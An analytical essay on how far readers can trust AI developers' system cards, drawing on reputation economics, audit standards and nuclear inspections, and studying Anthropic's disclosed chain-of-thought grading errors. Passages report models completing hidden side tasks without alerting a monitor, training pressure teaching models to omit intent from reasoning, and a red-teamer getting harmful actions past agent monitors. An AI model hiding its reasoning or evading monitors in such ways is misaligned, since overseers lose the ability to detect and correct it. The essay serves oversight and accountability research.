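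Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that such an arrangement can even be the best available. In their model, the person receiving advice has the hidden bias. If the bias might be large, both sides do best when the stakes start small and grow, because a biased person has reason to behave well while bigger decisions lie ahead. But the biggest decision comes last, when a biased person no longer has that reason.

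One exposed lie ends the game in Sobel's model, but real sources can often pass a lie off as a mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to sources whose own information is imperfect. Opportunists can then mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Dishonest safety evaluators probably have similar cover, since honest ones also make mistakes.

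Readers also tend to overrate a source when they learn the truth only some of the time. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of used phones whose public score counts the faults it admits and the lies buyers catch. Suppose the seller has 100 faulty phones, admits the fault in 60 cases and lies in 40, and buyers catch half the lies. The score will settle near 75% (60 out of 80), although the seller is honest only 60% of the time. Buyers who know they catch half the lies can double the 20 they caught and arrive at the correct 60%. In the model, the seller gains nothing from managing its reputation when buyers make this correction.

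Arcaklioglu and Eksin also find that building up a reputation and then exploiting it is usually no more profitable than holding it at a steady level. The apparent conflict with Sobel arises because their basic model gives every sale the same value. When they simulated seasonal demand, which made sales more valuable at some times than others, the cycle was more profitable. The claims in a system card also differ greatly in value, so saving up trust to exploit on an important claim remains a concern.

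Honest authors can also distort what they write when readers suspect them of bias. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) drops the assumption that a friendly adviser always tells the truth. An honest adviser who fears looking biased may give advice that a biased one would avoid, even when it is wrong, so that people will listen next time. If the adviser cares enough about future influence, the advice conveys no information. Similarly, a developer that sincerely believed a risk was very low might call it "low" to avoid sounding promotional. If readers came to rely on the sign test, a biased developer could leave a few unflattering typos in its card.

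### Forecasts that later results will confirm

Some accounting researchers have argued almost the opposite, that checking one part of what a company reports makes the unchecked part more truthful. They call this the confirmation hypothesis. When managers forecast next year's earnings, nobody can verify the forecast at the time, but a year later anyone can compare it with the company's audited accounts and see whether it was exaggerated. Managers who know this have a reason to forecast truthfully.

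*Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements* (Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar, 2012) tested the hypothesis using audit fees as a measure of how much verification companies buy. Companies that committed to higher fees issued forecasts more often. Their forecasts were also more specific, timely and accurate, and investors reacted to them more strongly. The accuracy result matters most here because nobody could test the forecasts when managers made them.

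But companies choose both their audits and their forecasts, so good management could explain both. In a summary of the working paper, Ball and colleagues (2010) report that the risk of lawsuits did not seem to drive the results, which held up under other versions of the analysis. These checks make the hypothesis more plausible, but a correlation can't rule out every other explanation.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 provided a better test, because it forced the firm's clients to change auditors. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues found in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* that these companies issued forecasts more often after the change. Better auditing may have been the reason, but companies whose auditor had just collapsed in a scandal also had an unusual need to reassure investors.

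Russell Lundholm, an accounting professor, wanted to apply the same discipline to estimates in companies' accounts, such as how many customers will fail to pay. In *Reporting on the Past*, he complains that financial reports never compare these estimates with what happened, and proposes that companies publish the comparison. Investors could then identify companies that had abused their discretion, and companies would estimate more carefully because they expected to be checked.

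The two theories disagree less than they seem to. The manager's exaggerated forecast and the opportunist's false safety claim may both be exposed eventually. But the manager needs investors to believe another forecast next year, while the opportunist already has the $10 million and may not need anyone's trust again. The prospect of verification gives an author reason to be honest about a claim that can't be checked yet if that same claim will be tested while the author still has something to lose. If only other claims will be tested, an opportunist can get those right and still lie about this one.

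Earnings forecasts meet the first condition unusually well, because the audited figure measures exactly what the manager predicted. Ball and colleagues warn that the effect is probably weaker for disclosures without such a direct link to later results, especially non-financial ones. The effect may also depend on a country's institutions. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure*, a study of companies outside the United States, argues that auditing adds more to the credibility of forecasts where institutions are stronger.

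The invented card's statement about incident reviews could meet the first condition if an auditor were due to open the incident records next year. Rerunning the public coding test wouldn't help, because the score has nothing to do with incidents. The claim that the model has no hidden aims is even less like an earnings forecast, because no scheduled result will confirm or refute it. The model might never act on such aims, or might do so only after the developer had stopped selling it. The confirmation hypothesis therefore gives some support to the 140 claims that insiders can test and very little to the 100 that nobody can.

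### Correct but incomplete documents

An author who expects checks may leave out bad results, which is safer than stating something false. Suppose a developer runs 50 safety tests, gets bad results on 5 and publishes only the other 45. Every published score is accurate, so a reader who spot-checks them will find nothing wrong. Readers will think the model passed every test, although it failed 10% of them.

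The search for tests omitted from a system card has to start outside the document, as it does for a company's unrecorded debts. To find unrecorded sales, the PCAOB suggests sampling shipping documents, since goods that left the warehouse should have a matching recorded sale. The equivalent for a system card might be the developer's computing logs, which should contain a trace of every test it ran, or its payments to outside testers, but the public can't see either.

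Nuclear inspectors call a country's declaration of its nuclear material *correct* if the items on it are accurate and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on correctness. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research center they had been inspecting.

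In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that adopt it. Inspectors can visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material and take environmental samples, because nuclear work tends to leave traces. The agency limits its conclusions to what its access can support. For a country with an ordinary safeguards agreement but no protocol, it concludes only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. It considers a conclusion about all of a country's material only if the protocol is in force. A spot checker could limit conclusions in the same way. Testing 60 claims from a group of 160 supports a conclusion about how accurate the group is, but not about whether the card is complete.

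Checks of correctness can still expose an omission when the declared items have to be consistent with each other. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated several operations over several years, so the declaration had to be incomplete. Similarly, if a system card mentions 15 serious incidents but describes only 12, a reader can tell that 3 are missing, unless its authors also remove the total.

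### Checks that authors can't prepare for

Suppose the checker of the invented card had told the developer in advance which 60 claims would be checked. The developer could have corrected the 3 errors among them and left the 5 or so in the other 100. The checker would then have found no errors and projected an error rate of zero. Keeping the random selection secret until after publication prevents this, because the developer can then improve its expected result only by taking more care over all 160 claims.

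Secrecy also discourages deliberate lies, but it works better against many lies than against one. Each of the 160 claims has a 37.5% chance of selection, and the checker catches 75% of errors in the claims selected, so a single false claim has a 28% chance of exposure. If the developer plants five, the checker has an 81% chance of catching at least one. A developer that wants to deceive therefore does best to tell one important lie and keep everything else accurate, much like the hostile source in Sobel's model. The lie is safest among the 240 claims that the public checker can't select, though an auditor with inside access could select from 140 of those.

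Checks after publication influence what authors write if the authors expect the check and fear the result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will later open the records and expose the false safety claim worth $10 million. The developer can then expect to lose money by lying only if exposure would cost it more than $50 million in fines and lost business. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $20 million. The developer must be required to keep its records, since it could otherwise lower the chance of exposure by deleting logs. Delaying the check also helps because details useful to competitors today may be harmless in three years.

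Tests that the auditor chooses can expose a developer that reports a score honestly but misleads readers because it prepared the product for that particular test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The cars passed, but on the road, according to US regulators, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions while driving, a test the software was not designed to detect.

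An auditor of an AI model can likewise write new questions that look like ordinary use after the developer has finished training. If the model does much worse on these than on the published test, the published score was a poor guide to its behavior, even if the developer reported it accurately in the card. If the results are similar, it is more reasonable to extend the published score to untested situations. The auditor learns less this way about claims that depend on the company's staff, such as the one about incident reviews. Inspecting at short notice is more useful for those claims. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can generally reach a location within 24 hours of asking, and sometimes within two hours if they are already at the site, which leaves little time to conceal problems.

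### What a vague claim reveals

Authors can also avoid failing a check by making only vague claims. It is very hard to refute "we tested the model extensively", but a claim that staff read 5,000 test conversations could turn out to be wrong.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued for treating such silence as bad news. Suppose four developers know that their models refuse 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% of dangerous requests, and each could prove its figure at no cost. The developer with 99% publishes, because readers would otherwise assume that its model was average. Readers then know that the silent developers have 95% at most, with an average of about 88%, so the developer with 95% publishes too. The developer with 90% follows for the same reason. Only the developer with 80% has nothing to gain from publishing, so readers can infer from its silence that its figure is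 the lowest.

The argument fails when precision has drawbacks. The details of a biology test could help someone make a weapon, and a full description of security measures could help a thief. Training methods are often trade secrets, and a contract may forbid a developer to publish an outside tester's results. Sometimes a document is vague only because nobody kept a count or the writer didn't realize that readers would want one.

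How much a vague claim should worry a reader depends on how often developers with good results are also vague. Suppose 20% of developers have bad results on some test, and 90% of those describe the results vaguely. If 30% of developers with good results are also vague, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a vague description raises the chance of bad results from 20% to 43%. But if the test concerns biological weapons, perhaps 80% of developers with good results are vague for security reasons. The ratio is then only about 1.1, and the chance rises to 22%.

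The reader should therefore ask whether the excuse fits the particular claim. Security may justify withholding the questions in a biology test, but it rarely justifies withholding how many there were. If the developer's previous card gave a number where the new one has only an adjective, a general policy of secrecy can't explain the change, though a new security concern might.

A developer with a good reason for secrecy can often still let someone check its claim. It can show the evidence to an auditor, as Anthropic did when it let METR read material redacted from the public report. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of a confidential results file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the developer later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed. Readers have more reason to suspect a developer that refuses every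 such option than one that only leaves out a number.

Punishing all vagueness would have its own drawback, because developers sometimes know things only roughly. A developer that can say only that AI has sped up its research "a good deal" might print "1.8 times" to satisfy its critics. Readers would then have a precise figure that nobody at the company had much confidence in.

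## Past claims that were unverifiable and were later settled

Some claims that outsiders couldn't test at publication become testable later, when the developer rechecks them, a reviewer gets inside access or a former employee talks. Whether those claims held up is the most direct evidence on carry-over, because it comes from AI developers' own documents instead of medical trials or company accounts. The best-documented cases concern whether a developer had graded its models on what they wrote in their private reasoning, which only insiders could know.

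### Grading a model's reasoning by accident

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reading it is one way to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scorer sees the reasoning and penalizes the model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the scorer.

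In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The error was confined to operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

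The error may have done little harm. A script that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would give the same score with or without access to the reasoning. But some of the scorers were preference models, which are AI models that judge how good a response is, and the reasoning could have affected their scores. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the attempts in which it reasoned at length, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. The error could have contributed to that, but so could the model's greater general ability.

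### What Anthropic had said before

It would be easy to assume that the April disclosure proved Anthropic's earlier statements false. Mostly it didn't.

Anthropic (2025) wrote a trial risk report on Claude Opus 4 and asked METR to review it. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions, including that nothing had made the model's reasoning misleadingly innocent, for example by penalizing the model for reasoning about deception. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first told METR privately that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report before publishing it.

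Anthropic could easily have given the wrong answer in good faith. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the report took six months and required information from hundreds of people, so whoever filled in the checklist probably relied on colleagues for much of it.

Anthropic made a much firmer claim about the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. On December 5, 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card saying that reinforcement learning had not rewarded or penalized the model based on the content of its reasoning. The April disclosure didn't contradict this, because Anthropic didn't name Opus 4.5 among the affected models.

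In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote only that it had "attempted to avoid" direct influences on the reasoning. It also disclosed a separate technical error that had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Both statements could be true, but a reader would naturally have concluded that the total exposure was below 0.01%. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a second error, which in Mythos Preview affected a share of episodes at least 800 times as large.

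In the Opus 4.6 card's test with the hidden side task, Opus 4.6 mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggested that its newer models might leave such things out because they had trained on older models' reasoning, or because they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers. That may be right, but the larger error is another possible cause, and readers in February couldn't consider it without the missing information.

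Another of Anthropic's claims about training was false. Anthropic wrote in the first version of the Opus 4.5 card that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test. It disclosed in a correction dated November 24, 2025, that it had also trained on puzzles from the public test set.

| Model | Original claim | What emerged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Training pressure on the reasoning was negligible (told privately to METR) | It may not have been negligible | Withdrawn |
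| Opus 4.5 | No rewards or penalties depended on the reasoning | Anthropic didn't list this model as affected in April | Not contradicted by the April disclosure |
| Opus 4.5 | Training used only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 | Training also used the public test set | False |
| Opus 4.6 | An error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of episodes | A second error had also exposed it | Possibly true, but incomplete |

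### What the incidents imply about other claims

The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) that at least two independent errors had exposed the reasoning, and that Anthropic should have changed its processes after noticing the first. It counts Opus 4 as a third incident, which it attributes to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training. The same kind of mistake could ruin other safety evidence. For example, if a developer accidentally trained a model on scenarios resembling its safety tests, the model might learn to recognize tests and behave well only in them. Redwood expects these mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI and people check less of it.

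Redwood also thinks the larger error would have been easy to catch. Inspecting 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have revealed it in a few hours, if the inspector knew what to look for. Another test is to change only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and see whether the scores change. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It admits that it is speculating about what happened inside the company, but it guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all hid the reasoning.

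The timing weakens one part of the argument. Anthropic disclosed the smaller Opus 4.6 error by February 6, 2026, and its staff were widely using an early version of Mythos Preview by February 24. Unless Anthropic had found the error much earlier, it had little time to apply the lesson to Mythos Preview. But METR had already warned Anthropic during the 2025 review to avoid unnecessary training pressure on reasoning.

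Redwood doesn't think the incidents represent the quality of Anthropic's safety work more broadly. Anthropic's risk claims didn't rely much on trusting the reasoning, so protecting it wasn't a top priority. Redwood believes that Anthropic takes more care over the central parts of its safety plan.

The caveat fits Mythos Preview better than Opus 4. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence that any leading model would give a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. But one of the three main claims in the Opus 4 report was that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR only "mostly" agreed, partly because training pressure could have taught the model to leave its motives out. Anthropic's factual error was therefore relevant to a central claim.

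How far to extend the doubt depends on the reference class, the group of claims that the known failures represent. Statements that something never entered training are a better class than all of Anthropic's safety claims, which different teams produced by different methods, or claims about reasoning, which leave out the false statement about ARC-AGI-1. A statement that something never entered training depends on every team following the rule, so one team's mistake can make it false without the author knowing.

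Anthropic makes several claims like this in the Mythos Preview update, including that it didn't build near-copies of its alignment tests for training and that it doesn't directly train against its monitors. The incidents are a good reason to trust these claims less. They are a much weaker reason to doubt the result of a single experiment, such as the 3.8% success rate, because one team could have run and checked all of it.

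Anthropic has since disclosed other incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's August report, lists sections on training directly on misaligned behavior and on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These incidents make it harder to treat the problem as limited to reasoning, though leaving an agent unmonitored is a failure of supervision rather than a training error.

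### What reviewers with inside access found

METR's 2025 review is the closest thing to a count of how often a developer's internal claims hold up under inspection. METR rated 16 claims from the Opus 4 report, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with two. One of those two was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

Most of the 16 claims were judgements, such as that a particular route to catastrophe contributed little risk. METR could agree with a judgement because the argument seemed sound, without checking every fact behind it, so the score of 14 out of 16 is weaker confirmation than it appears. The five subjects on which METR requested more detail give a better idea of how it handled facts.

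| Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of Anthropic's monitors | Anthropic shared evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model | Anthropic shared evidence |
| Growth in effective computing power between models | Anthropic shared estimates that METR couldn't directly verify |
| Training pressure on the reasoning | Anthropic changed its answer |
| Whistleblowing about the risk report | Anthropic stated that it had received no relevant reports |

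Anthropic changed one answer out of five, which is a high rate, but METR chose subjects that seemed important to its assessment, so the rate can't be generalized to all of Anthropic's internal claims. METR also planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with those answers. METR did confirm that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and that its reasons for them were justified on balance, which public readers couldn't have checked.

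METR's final review also lists fewer issues than METR found. It lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. Those fixes improved the published report, but anyone judging how often Anthropic's unreviewed documents are wrong would need to count the issues in the first draft.

METR's later reviews had mixed results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, finds the evidence "generally clearly represented". METR published it on March 12, almost four weeks before Anthropic disclosed the larger training error in the same model. Outside reviews should be cited with their dates because the developer's later discoveries can make them outdated. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disputed Anthropic's evidence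 but not its conclusion, as described earlier, so it should count as one claim disputed and another supported.

Reviewers with inside access learn more when they can test the system as well as read about it. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get harmful actions past the monitors Anthropic uses on its staff's AI agents. An early monitor largely withstood 5 of 10 moderately difficult strategies, and an improved one withstood the equivalent of 7.5. The best strategy almost always got past both. Anthropic reported these results in the Mythos Preview update, adding that none of the new weaknesses was as severe as those it already knew about. A claim that the monitoring was reliable would have been partly right, but only attacking the real system could have shown which attacks it withstood.

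### Whether visible errors gave any warning

The visible errors in the Opus 4.6 card were evidence about Anthropic's proofreading, but readers could not have inferred from them the larger training error, which involved the scoring code. Anthropic lowered one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%, corrected the name of another test and reworded its account of a promise from the Opus 4.5 card. The original promise was to write risk reports for future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. Anthropic's account had left out both "frontier" and "clearly". The correction restored only "frontier", so the promise still sounds stricter than it was.

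The Opus 4.5 card misdescribed the ARC-AGI-1 training data, an error readers could not see. It also charted the model's scores on the public test set, which Anthropic later replaced with scores the test's foundation had measured on a semi-private set. A reader who compared the original chart with the foundation's figures could have noticed the discrepancy, and would then have had good reason to ask about the training data too. Both mistakes may have come from confusing the sets of puzzles.

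The Mythos Preview case shows why this doubt should not be applied too widely. The model's card had two charts with apparently reversed labels and a quotation from the wrong model, but a companion document published the same day contained Anthropic's admission about the 8% of episodes. Readers who dismissed everything Anthropic published that day because of the card's errors would also have dismissed this admission, which was damaging to Anthropic and which the company had little reason to invent.

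These three cases fit the idea that errors carry over when they share a cause, but they are too few to measure how often that happens. Suppose 10% of insider-only claims are false in documents with few visible errors and 15% are false in documents with many. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 680 settled claims from each group. Getting 680 would take every insider-testable claim in about ten cards like the invented one. The researcher would actually need more than 680 per group, because claims in the same card tend to be true or false together.

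### Keeping a record of claims

Anyone can start collecting such evidence, but they have to record the claims before the outcomes are known. On the day a card comes out, they should draw perhaps 20 claims at random from those that only insiders can test. For each claim, they should copy the exact words and note what evidence would settle it, who holds that evidence and when to check again. They should also estimate the probability that the claim is true, so that later results can show whether readers like them trust developers too much or too little.

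The exact words matter because a paraphrase can change the verdict. The Opus 4.6 claim might still count as supported if the keeper had recorded it as "an error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of episodes", but the second error would probably contradict "Anthropic exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of episodes". The record therefore needs to add "incomplete" to Zhao's three verdicts, for true statements that gave readers a false impression.

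The keeper should also record the size of each error. In the system card for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 82.62% to 82.07% after improved checks flagged 11 unintended solutions. The error was too small to affect most decisions.

Unsettled claims have to stay on the list. Suppose that after two years, 5 of the 20 claims have been supported and 1 contradicted, with 14 still open. The error rate among the settled claims is 1 in 6, or 17%, but the rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 5%, if every open claim is true, to 75%, if every one is false. Collecting cases from the news would give an even more misleading rate, because claims that turn out to be true rarely make the news.

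### Why candid developers supply most of the cases

Almost all the cases above come from Anthropic. That is only weak evidence that its claims are less reliable than other developers', because Anthropic publishes long risk reports, has let METR read unredacted drafts and has disclosed errors that outsiders would probably never have found.

When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models too. Without this disclosure, OpenAI would still misleadingly look better than Anthropic on this point. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that GPT-5.5 was unaffected and that tests found no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals a model's behavior, though OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that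 are harder to measure. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

A record keeper who knew what share of its false claims each developer disclosed could correct for candor, but outsiders don't know those shares. Suppose two developers each make 100 insider-only claims, 10 of them false, and one discloses 8 of its false claims while the other discloses 1. Dividing each count by the share disclosed (8 ÷ 0.8 and 1 ÷ 0.1) gives the correct total of 10 for both. Even if the shares were known, an estimate based on one disclosed case would be very unreliable.

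A fairer comparison would have the same auditor check the same number of randomly chosen claims at every developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step in that direction, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information. METR reports that it also had more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. But all four companies took part voluntarily, so the report leaves out any developer that refused.

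When disclosure is voluntary, developers are also more likely to admit faults that do them little damage. Anthropic could report the grading error while still rating the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. A fault that would force a developer to withdraw its main product would be much harder to announce, so the disclosed errors are probably milder than the undisclosed ones. Former employees can reveal some of those. Meta's denial that it had inflated Llama 4's scores, for example, stood until LeCun contradicted it.

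## What readers, auditors and regulators should do with the result

After finding three errors that all favored the developer, the reader of the invented card expects 18.8% of its insider-only claims to be false. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a false claim could do and how hard it would be to avoid relying on it.

### Decision thresholds

Suppose someone can either rely on a claim or take a precaution, such as testing the claim first. If the precaution removes the risk completely, it is worth taking whenever the chance that the claim is false is above a threshold:

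threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ average loss if the claim is false

The card might list Portuguese legal documents in the training data. A law firm could test the model's legal Portuguese for $1,000, and would waste $4,000 on setup if it relied on the claim and the claim was false. The test is therefore worth buying only if the claim has more than a 25% chance of being false. At 18.8%, relying on the claim costs the firm an average of $752, which is less than the price of the test, so the firm should skip it.

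The same firm might care more about a claim that the developer deletes customers' files after 30 days. If a contractual guarantee would cost $12,000 in legal fees and a false claim would cost the firm $100,000 on average, the threshold is 12%.

A decision to release the model might depend on the claim that staff reviewed every safety incident. Letting an auditor read the incident records first would delay the release, at a cost of $5 million. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 5% chance that a fault nobody examined will cause an accident costing $10 billion. The average loss from a false claim is then $500 million, so the audit is worth the delay if the chance that the claim is false is above 1%.

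| Claim | Threshold | Before the check (9.7% false) | No errors found (8.4%) | Three favorable errors (18.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data included Portuguese legal documents | 25% | Rely on it | Rely on it | Rely on it |
| Developer deletes files after 30 days | 12% | Rely on it | Rely on it | Get a guarantee |
| Staff reviewed every incident | 1% | Open the records | Open the records | Open the records |

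The spot check changes only the decision about the files. The release decision required better evidence from the start, and even a perfect result on 60 public claims couldn't have replaced the incident records.

The release decision is also the least sensitive to the invented inputs. Different assumptions about the authors gave estimates from about 8% to 29%, all far above 1%. The law firm's decision about legal Portuguese is less secure, because the highest estimate, 29%, is above its threshold.

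Thresholds also depend on whose losses count. If the developer would pay only a tenth of the accident's cost, its average loss would be $50 million and its threshold 10%. An executive who counted only the company's losses would release the model at 9.7% and delay it at 18.8%. A regulator who counted the whole $10 billion would delay it in both cases.

### What readers can do

A reader who discounts a claim still acts on it, but more cautiously. The law firm could try the model for a month before signing a one-year contract.

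Independent evidence, when there is any, is a better basis for judging unverifiable claims than the errors in the checkable ones. A news story that repeats a developer's system card adds no evidence, because the information still comes from the developer. An outside laboratory's test adds more, especially if the developer couldn't choose the questions or block the results.

A reader who can't find independent evidence for a claim can suspend judgement, which means deciding as if the card didn't contain the claim, without treating it as false. Someone who has to act anyway can look for an option that is acceptable whether or not the claim is true, such as a guarantee that makes the developer pay for any leaked files. A journalist or researcher can attribute the claim to the developer instead of stating it as fact.

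### Where an auditor should look next

Testing more of the invented card's public claims would improve the estimate of their error rate, but it's a poor way to learn about the claims only insiders can test. Suppose an auditor tests another 60 public claims and finds no errors. With the original assumptions about the three types of author, the expected share of false insider-only claims would rise from 18.8% to about 29%, because 3 errors, all favorable, in 120 claims fit a slanted author better than a slip-prone one.

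Testing the insider-only claims directly is much more useful. Suppose the auditor picks 10 of the 140 at random and asks for the logs behind them. If all 10 are true, the expected share of false claims among the rest falls to about 8%. If 4 are false, it rises to about 39%. Ten claims can shift the estimate this much because slanted authors would get all 10 right only 0.6% of the time. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every false claim and that the developer can't alter the logs.

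### Types of audit opinion

An auditor who has finished gathering evidence has to summarize it. Company auditors give a clean opinion if they find that the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions that could affect the decisions of people who use them. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) defines three other opinions:

- A *qualified* opinion means that the accounts are sound except for a specific problem.
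- An *adverse* opinion means that the accounts as a whole are wrong.
- A *disclaimer* means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to give an opinion.

The type of modified opinion an auditor gives depends on whether the auditor has found a material misstatement or lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them.

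| Finding | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence of misstatement | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

Auditors of system cards could borrow these categories. They could give a clean opinion despite a few misprints that affect nobody's decisions. They would give a qualified opinion if one score on an important biology test were inflated, and an adverse opinion if a grading script had distorted most of the safety scores. If the developer refused to show its incident records, they would qualify the opinion if little else depended on those records, and disclaim an opinion if the whole case for release depended on them.

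The 18.8% estimate is a reason for an auditor to ask for more records and, if the developer refuses, to consider a disclaimer of opinion. Under ISA 580, serious doubts about managers' integrity can also require a disclaimer. The estimate can't justify an adverse opinion, because it isn't evidence that any particular claim is false.

When managers restrict an audit in a way likely to affect the opinion, the auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells those who oversee them, usually the board, and tries to get the evidence another way. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, IAASA requires the auditor to resign where practicable and otherwise to disclaim an opinion. An auditor of a system card could follow the same steps when a developer withholds logs. But if the developer can veto publication, as Anthropic could with METR's 2026 review,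 the public may never see an unfavorable opinion.

Under IAASA's rules, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. If the same rule applied to system cards, an audit of the entire invented card might always end in a disclaimer, however carefully the developer had written it, because nobody can test 100 of its 400 claims. It would be more useful to agree at the outset to audit only the 300 testable claims, and to say prominently that the opinion doesn't cover the rest.

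The standard also allows for rare cases in which the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but still can't form an opinion because of how the uncertainties might interact. This problem may be more common in safety cases than in company accounts. In the invented safety case, each of the four unverifiable claims is probably true, but there is a 48% chance that at least one is false.

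### Corrections, inspections and penalties

Regulators can demand a correction, inspect the developer or penalize it. They need only evidence of an error to demand a correction, because a wrong number misleads readers whether someone mistyped it or invented it.

An inspection requires only a reasonable suspicion. The three favorable errors on the invented card raised the chance of its authors being slanted to 34%, which is enough to justify spending a few days examining the incident records. A regulator should also inspect some developers at random, because inspecting only those with embarrassing errors in their documents would reveal nothing about the rest.

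A 34% chance of slant is well short of what a penalty requires, because in an American civil case the state normally has to show that a violation is more likely than not. Even proof of slant wouldn't show that a particular statement was false. The regulator can use the estimate to decide where to look, but it has to build its case on what it finds.

### California's law on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some errors in system cards illegal. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has extra rules for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

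Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make one about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so if an executive sincerely believes that staff reviewed every incident, but says so without asking anyone, the statement might not be exempt.

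Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the section on penalties doesn't.

Most of the errors a spot checker finds would be legal under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An inflated coding score probably has nothing to do with such a risk, but a false claim about incident reviews might. A statement can be misleading even if every word is true. A false claim that a model has no hidden aims could be legal if the developer believed it on reasonable grounds.

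*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while empowering government to check their claims. The law's text provides more clearly for the trust than for the checking. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the law passed, lists several amendments made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept protections for employees who work on critical safety risks and report violations. Such reports may be the most likely way for a false internal claim to come out.

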